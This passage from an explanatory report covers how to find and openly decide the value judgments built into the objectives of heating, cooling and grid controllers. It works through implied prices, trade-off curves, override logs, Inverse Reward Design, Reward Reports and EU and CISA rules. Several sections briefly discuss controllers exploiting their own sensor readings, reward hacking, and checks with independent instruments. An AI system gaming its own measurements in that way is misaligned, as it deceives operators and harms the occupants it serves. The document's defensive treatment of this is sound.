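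Engineers can refer any particular choice to someone else, but they can't refer all of them. They first have to notice that a choice affects people, judge that it is worth somebody's time, and decide whom to ask, since a landlord may give a different answer from the tenants.

Many of these choices are too trivial to bother with, and a manager who had to approve every one would soon stop reading them. Ohnesorge's definition helps exclude trivial choices, because it counts a choice as value-laden only if the evidence doesn't settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Rudner's argument also implies that choices with small stakes need little care, as in his belt buckle example.

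But it can be hard to tell in advance which choices are trivial. Ohnesorge gives the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit as an example of a harmless one. It is harmless on a thermometer, but in a building reward with a fixed penalty per degree, switching units changes how much weight comfort gets. An engineer can test whether a choice is trivial by changing the setting within reasonable limits and checking whether anyone's conditions change noticeably, in winter as well as on a mild day in July. Small effects can also add up for the same person. If four choices each make the corner office half a degree colder, the person who works there loses two degrees, even though each choice looked trivial when checked alone.

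## Ways to find the value judgments and decide them openly

Someone has to examine the whole objective to notice small choices that together disadvantage the same person. Some ways of examining it require only the controller's settings, while others require a simulator or an afternoon of the manager's time.

### Working out the implied prices

The easiest method needs only the formula, the units of each term and the price of energy. As with the building rewards, the auditor converts each weight into a price, then puts it in terms the manager uses. Suppose a controller on the office floor treats one degree as worth 4,000 watts. At 15 cents per kWh, that is 60 cents an hour, or 3 cents an hour for each of the 20 people who work there. A manager can question that amount more easily than a weight of 0.5.

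How engineers express a setting can affect whether managers understand it. Luo and colleagues made their cooling controller plan over a fixed period instead of discounting the future, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

An auditor also has to check that the formula does what it appears to do. Luo and colleagues found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the limits. If an engineer enters a limit of 75 °F as the bare number 75 and the sensor reports in Celsius, the limit has no effect until the room reaches 75 °C. Feeding the software an invented reading of 30 °C would expose the mistake. The team ran similar tests on their model, changing one setting at a time, and found that the predictions of early versions did not depend on the settings the controller was supposed to choose.

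This method is weakest at finding omissions. If the objective leaves out fresh air, fresh air has zero weight, but no line in the formula shows this. The auditor has to list what people in the building care about and check the formula for each item.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off curve

A manager can't tell from a price per degree how cold the floor will get. To find out, an engineer can run the controller at many weights, usually in simulation, and plot energy use against discomfort. The manager picks a point on the curve, and the software uses the weight that produced it.

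Liebeskind and colleagues plotted such curves for their simulated house in Brussels. Raising the weight from 1,500 to 8,000 watts per degree increased the energy use of the two learned controllers by 5% and 9%, and cut discomfort to about a seventh of its previous level. With model predictive control, energy use rose by 3% and discomfort fell by just over half. Many families would probably accept those increases in energy use, but they couldn't have predicted these results from the weights. The team concludes that a single published weight is informative only if readers know where it lies in the range that matters.

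A point on the curve also carries over to new software better than a weight does. The same weight can give quite different results with different algorithms, but the team was able to get nearly the same energy use and discomfort from each algorithm by choosing a suitable weight for it. Another option is a discomfort budget. Liebeskind and colleagues cite work by Shi and Jones (2026) in which the user sets a maximum number of degree-hours of discomfort and the controller adjusts its temperature limits to stay within it.

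Drawing the curve takes some computing. Training one learned controller took about ten minutes on a powerful processor, so training one for each of twelve weights would take about two hours, but the team also ran 128 tuning trials for each weight. A building owner without a simulator would have to try the weights on real occupants.

The curve can mislead if the test weather is unusual. Model predictive control mostly gave the better trade-off in the cold test periods, while one learned controller did better in the mildest period. The curve also shows only totals, so a plan that gives ten desks 10 degree-hours of discomfort each appears at the same point as a plan that gives one desk all 100. The manager therefore needs to see a curve for the worst desk as well.

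### Comparing concrete situations

Experts can supply some rules in advance, as grid operators did for the RL2Grid benchmark. But the facility managers in the cooling trials found it much easier to judge a particular situation than to list every rule. An engineer can therefore show a manager pairs of simulated days and ask which is better.

Each answer puts a limit on the weight. Suppose one day uses 10 kWh more than another but has 5 fewer degree-hours of discomfort. If the manager prefers the first day, avoiding a degree-hour must be worth at least 2 kWh. In the next pair, the extra 10 kWh avoids only 2 degree-hours. If the manager now prefers the day that uses less energy, avoiding a degree-hour is worth at most 5 kWh. The weight is therefore between 2,000 and 5,000 watts per degree. A third pair, in which the extra energy comes to 3 kWh for each degree-hour avoided, would narrow the range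 further.

Contradictory answers can also be useful. The manager might accept using 4 kWh more to avoid a degree-hour of discomfort in one pair but reject using 3 kWh more in another. The manager may have been careless, or may have answered differently because the same person was cold all day in the first pair, while everyone took a turn being cold in the second. If the second explanation is right, the objective needs a term for how the discomfort is shared, because changing the weights can't account for it.

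Luo and colleagues suggest teaching such controllers with more direct human feedback, but only as future work. Their trials show that managers can judge cases, but not that these judgments lead to better objectives. The number of pairs also grows as the objective gains terms, and people get tired. A manager who works in a warm room may be a poor judge of how much a cold one matters, so the people in the cold room should answer some of the questions.

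### Logging overrides and complaints

Operators reveal what they want when they overrule a controller. A useful log records the sensor readings, the controller's command, what the operator did instead and why. An engineer can group the entries and look for situations where the objective repeatedly leads to the wrong command. PJM's dispatchers, for example, sometimes forced the batteries' signal back to full output by hand. A count of those interventions, with the reasons for them, would have been early evidence that the signal was at fault.

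A company can collect similar evidence before a controller takes over. In Ali and colleagues' hotel system, the learned part gives advice that the building doesn't carry out, so the team can compare it with what the old controls did. One of their measures for new versions is how often the advice would move the valve in the physically sensible direction when the two differ by at least five percentage points of valve opening. This can catch a controller that would close the cooling valve in a hot room. It is less useful for finding a bad trade-off, because cooling a room slightly less can make physical sense and still annoy the guest.

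Logs can also be wrong. The hotel software listed 78 of 104 units as active while another part of it was withholding their commands. Tests caught the error before it reached the hotel. An auditor relying on the status column would have credited the learned controller with temperatures that the old controller produced.

Only people with access to the controls can override them. A cold office worker without access may bring in a fan heater, which appears in the building's data only as extra electricity use. A lack of overrides may also mean that operators are too busy to intervene. Complaints therefore belong in the same log as overrides. Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as a sign that a system's specification may need changing, which is better than treating complaints as errors to average out.

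### Checking with a separate instrument

Operators can check whether the controller is exploiting its own readings by using a separate instrument that the controller doesn't read and can affect only by changing the real outcome. The controller's own readings can't show the exploitation. For the office floor, the instrument could be a few cheap temperature loggers on desks, with no connection to the heating system.

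Ali and colleagues made this a design principle: "verify with an instrument the system cannot touch". To measure savings, they use a statistical model that predicts how much energy a hotel would have used under its old controls:

saving = predicted energy use under the old controls − metered energy use

They fit this model only to days when the old controls were running, and it takes no input from the learned controller. In one test at a second hotel, it predicted total energy use over 46 days to within 0.07%. Over a different 43-day period it was off by 7.85%, which the team attributes to a change in how much energy the building used in similar weather. An error that large could hide a real 5% saving or make it look as if there was one when there wasn't.

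The team calculates that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks of live operation, and a 5% saving about four months. A hotel that judges its new controller after two weeks could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Even a precise measurement would cover only energy, so the hotel would need separate evidence about guests' comfort.

Simple comparisons between sensors can also help. When only one chiller was running in the cooling trials, the water leaving it should have been the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe downstream. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other and found that some sensors had drifted. This check can expose a faulty thermometer, but even accurate pipe thermometers don't measure comfort.

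A check also stops being independent if people start to optimise for it. If the manager adjusts the weight every month until the readings from the desk loggers look good, conditions at the desks without loggers may get worse. Moving the loggers unpredictably would make this less likely.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

The methods so far help people correct an objective. Another approach makes the controller itself less certain that the objective is right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular test conditions in mind. From the reward and those conditions, the software infers which goals the designer might have had:

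probability of a goal, given the reward ∝ probability of the goal beforehand × probability that a designer with that goal would write this reward for those conditions

Suppose an engineer writes an objective that covers temperature and energy but not fresh air, and the controller starts with a 50% probability that the engineer cares about fresh air. If the engineer tested the objective in a building where the windows were always open, closing the ventilation dampers did no harm. The engineer could have written the same objective whether or not they cared about fresh air, so the probability stays at 50%.

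If the test building was sealed, the omission is more informative. An engineer who cared about fresh air would probably have noticed the stale air and added a term. Suppose such an engineer would leave it out 10% of the time, and one who didn't care would leave it out 90% of the time:

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Now the controller runs in a sealed office, where closing the dampers saves $5 a day but does $40 of harm if fresh air matters. If there is a 50% chance that it matters, the expected harm is $20, so the controller should keep the dampers open. At 10%, the expected harm is $4, so closing them is slightly better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their agents averse to risk, which could favour keeping the dampers open even at 10%. They report results suggesting that this reduces harmful side effects and reward hacking in new conditions, such as types of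 terrain the designer hadn't considered.

A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), describes software that has the designer choose among candidate rewards and learns from the choices. The possible goals can be more varied than the candidate rewards. For instance, a designer might choose between simple penalties per degree, while the possible goals include one that treats severe cold as disproportionately bad.

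Both versions assume that the designer picked a reward that works nearly as well as possible in the test conditions. That is doubtful for buildings, where engineers often keep a default weight. A default that nobody thought about is poor evidence of what anybody wants. The software also can't infer that fresh air matters unless somebody has thought to include it among the possible goals. Even a perfect inference reveals only what the engineer wanted, which may not be what the tenants want.

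### Written records of objectives

Developers of machine-learning systems already have standard formats for describing trained models (model cards) and datasets (datasheets). *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a third document, the Reward Report, to describe what the system optimises. Developers would write it in advance, so that the people affected could discuss the objective and regulators could evaluate it. Thomas Gilbert and his colleagues set out the format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

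For the office floor, a useful entry would give the weight, its units and its price in cents per person. It would also record which other weights the engineer tried and in what weather, who chose between them, and when someone will review the choice.

A proposal for such reports is not evidence that anyone has adopted them, and a report may not influence any decision. If the engineer writes it after choosing the weight, it only explains a decision that the tenants can no longer affect. It can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues relaxed some of their limits during the trials, so a report written at the start would have described a stricter controller than the one that ran. Software that required a new entry in the report for every change to a weight would prevent this, but it would also encourage people to give uninformative reasons such as "tuning".

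### An audit of the office floor

Suppose the office floor from the opening example has 20 staff, four of them at the window desks. The radiators run on an electric heat pump, and electricity costs 15 cents per kWh. The auditor expresses as many choices as possible in one unit, the value of sparing one person one degree of cold for one hour.

The controller's weight of 4,000 watts per degree gives 3 cents, as above. The lack of a separate valve for the window side also implies a price. The four people there are three degrees too cold for 1,000 hours a year, which makes 12,000 degree-hours. A valve would cost $3,000 and last ten years, and the extra heat would cost $90 a year:

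($300 + $90) ÷ 12,000 = 3.25 cents

Anyone who considers the valve too expensive therefore values a degree-hour at less than 3.25 cents. The heating schedule leaves four cleaners working for two and a half hours each night at three degrees below the daytime setpoint, a total of 30 degree-hours. Keeping the heating on for them would use 4 kWh and cost 60 cents, or 2 cents per degree-hour.

| Choice | Implied price of a degree-hour | Who is affected | Who should decide |
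|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 4,000 watts per degree | 3 cents | All 20 staff, and whoever pays for heat | The manager, after staff have seen the trade-off curve |
| No separate valve for the windows | Under 3.25 cents | Four people at the windows | The landlord and tenant, after consulting those four |
| Heating off at 10 p.m. | Under 2 cents | Four cleaners | The manager, after asking the cleaners |
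| No price on pollution | None, but emissions count for nothing | People outside the building | The landlord and tenant, within any legal limits |
| No measurement of fresh air | None, but fresh air counts for nothing | People in crowded meetings | Whoever is responsible for health and safety |
| Filling gaps in sensor data | Unknown until someone simulates a failure | People near the failed sensor | The engineer, who should report the results |

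The audit's most useful finding is that the controller will spend up to 3 cents to spare a member of staff a degree-hour of cold, while the schedule rules out spending 2 cents to do the same for a cleaner. This may be an oversight by someone who didn't know when the cleaners came, or it may be reasonable, because people who are moving about need less warmth. The manager can find out by asking the cleaners directly, since they probably work for a contractor and would not hear about a staff survey.

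A common unit also shows which choices depend on each other. If the manager and staff agree on 5 cents, the valve becomes worthwhile, the weight should rise to about 6,700 watts, and the heating should stay on for the cleaners. Even 5 cents is small compared with wages. The present weight implies 3 cents, which is 0.1% of the hourly cost of an employee who costs $30 an hour. If one degree of cold reduces that employee's work by more than 0.1%, the present weight is too low even for an employer who cares only about money.

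The unit treats three degrees of cold for one person as equal to one degree for three people, which is a value judgment. Someone who thinks the window staff have the stronger claim could reject the 3.25-cent calculation and set a minimum temperature for every desk instead.

### What official rules ask

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives or health, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such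 as lifts.

The same amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. According to the amendment, systems meant solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" have no safety function. A controller that balances office comfort against energy use will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk duties, whatever weight it gives each.

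A controller on a power grid is more likely to qualify as high-risk, because its failure could endanger people. But it is unclear whether a controller that correctly pursues a badly chosen objective has failed. PJM's batteries followed their signal correctly while making shortages worse. The European Union says the high-risk requirements address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency. The requirements could give a regulator grounds to ask about a hidden weight, but they don't settle how much one district's power supply should count against another's.

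If a company lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Regulators may have to decide whether a new weight counts as a significant change.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more practical, voluntary guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from five other countries. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers AI in equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, including building management systems.

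Several of its recommendations match the methods above. It advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, and to train staff to check the outputs against other sensors or their own senses. Operators should know how many false alarms and misses to expect, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real ones. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control.

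CISA comes closest to discussing the choice of objective in a fictional example about predicting failures in an industrial generator. The goal is to detect failures 30 days ahead, and the listed stakeholders are the operations team, the maintenance staff and the equipment's owners. They don't include customers who might lose power. The only harm listed under "Risk" is that the company might replace equipment too early, with no mention of a missed failure.

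The example also sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The guidance doesn't explain who should choose such targets or how to trade one against another. If one alarm setting cut downtime by 30% and costs by 10%, while another cut both by 20%, each would miss a target, and the company would have to decide which miss was worse.
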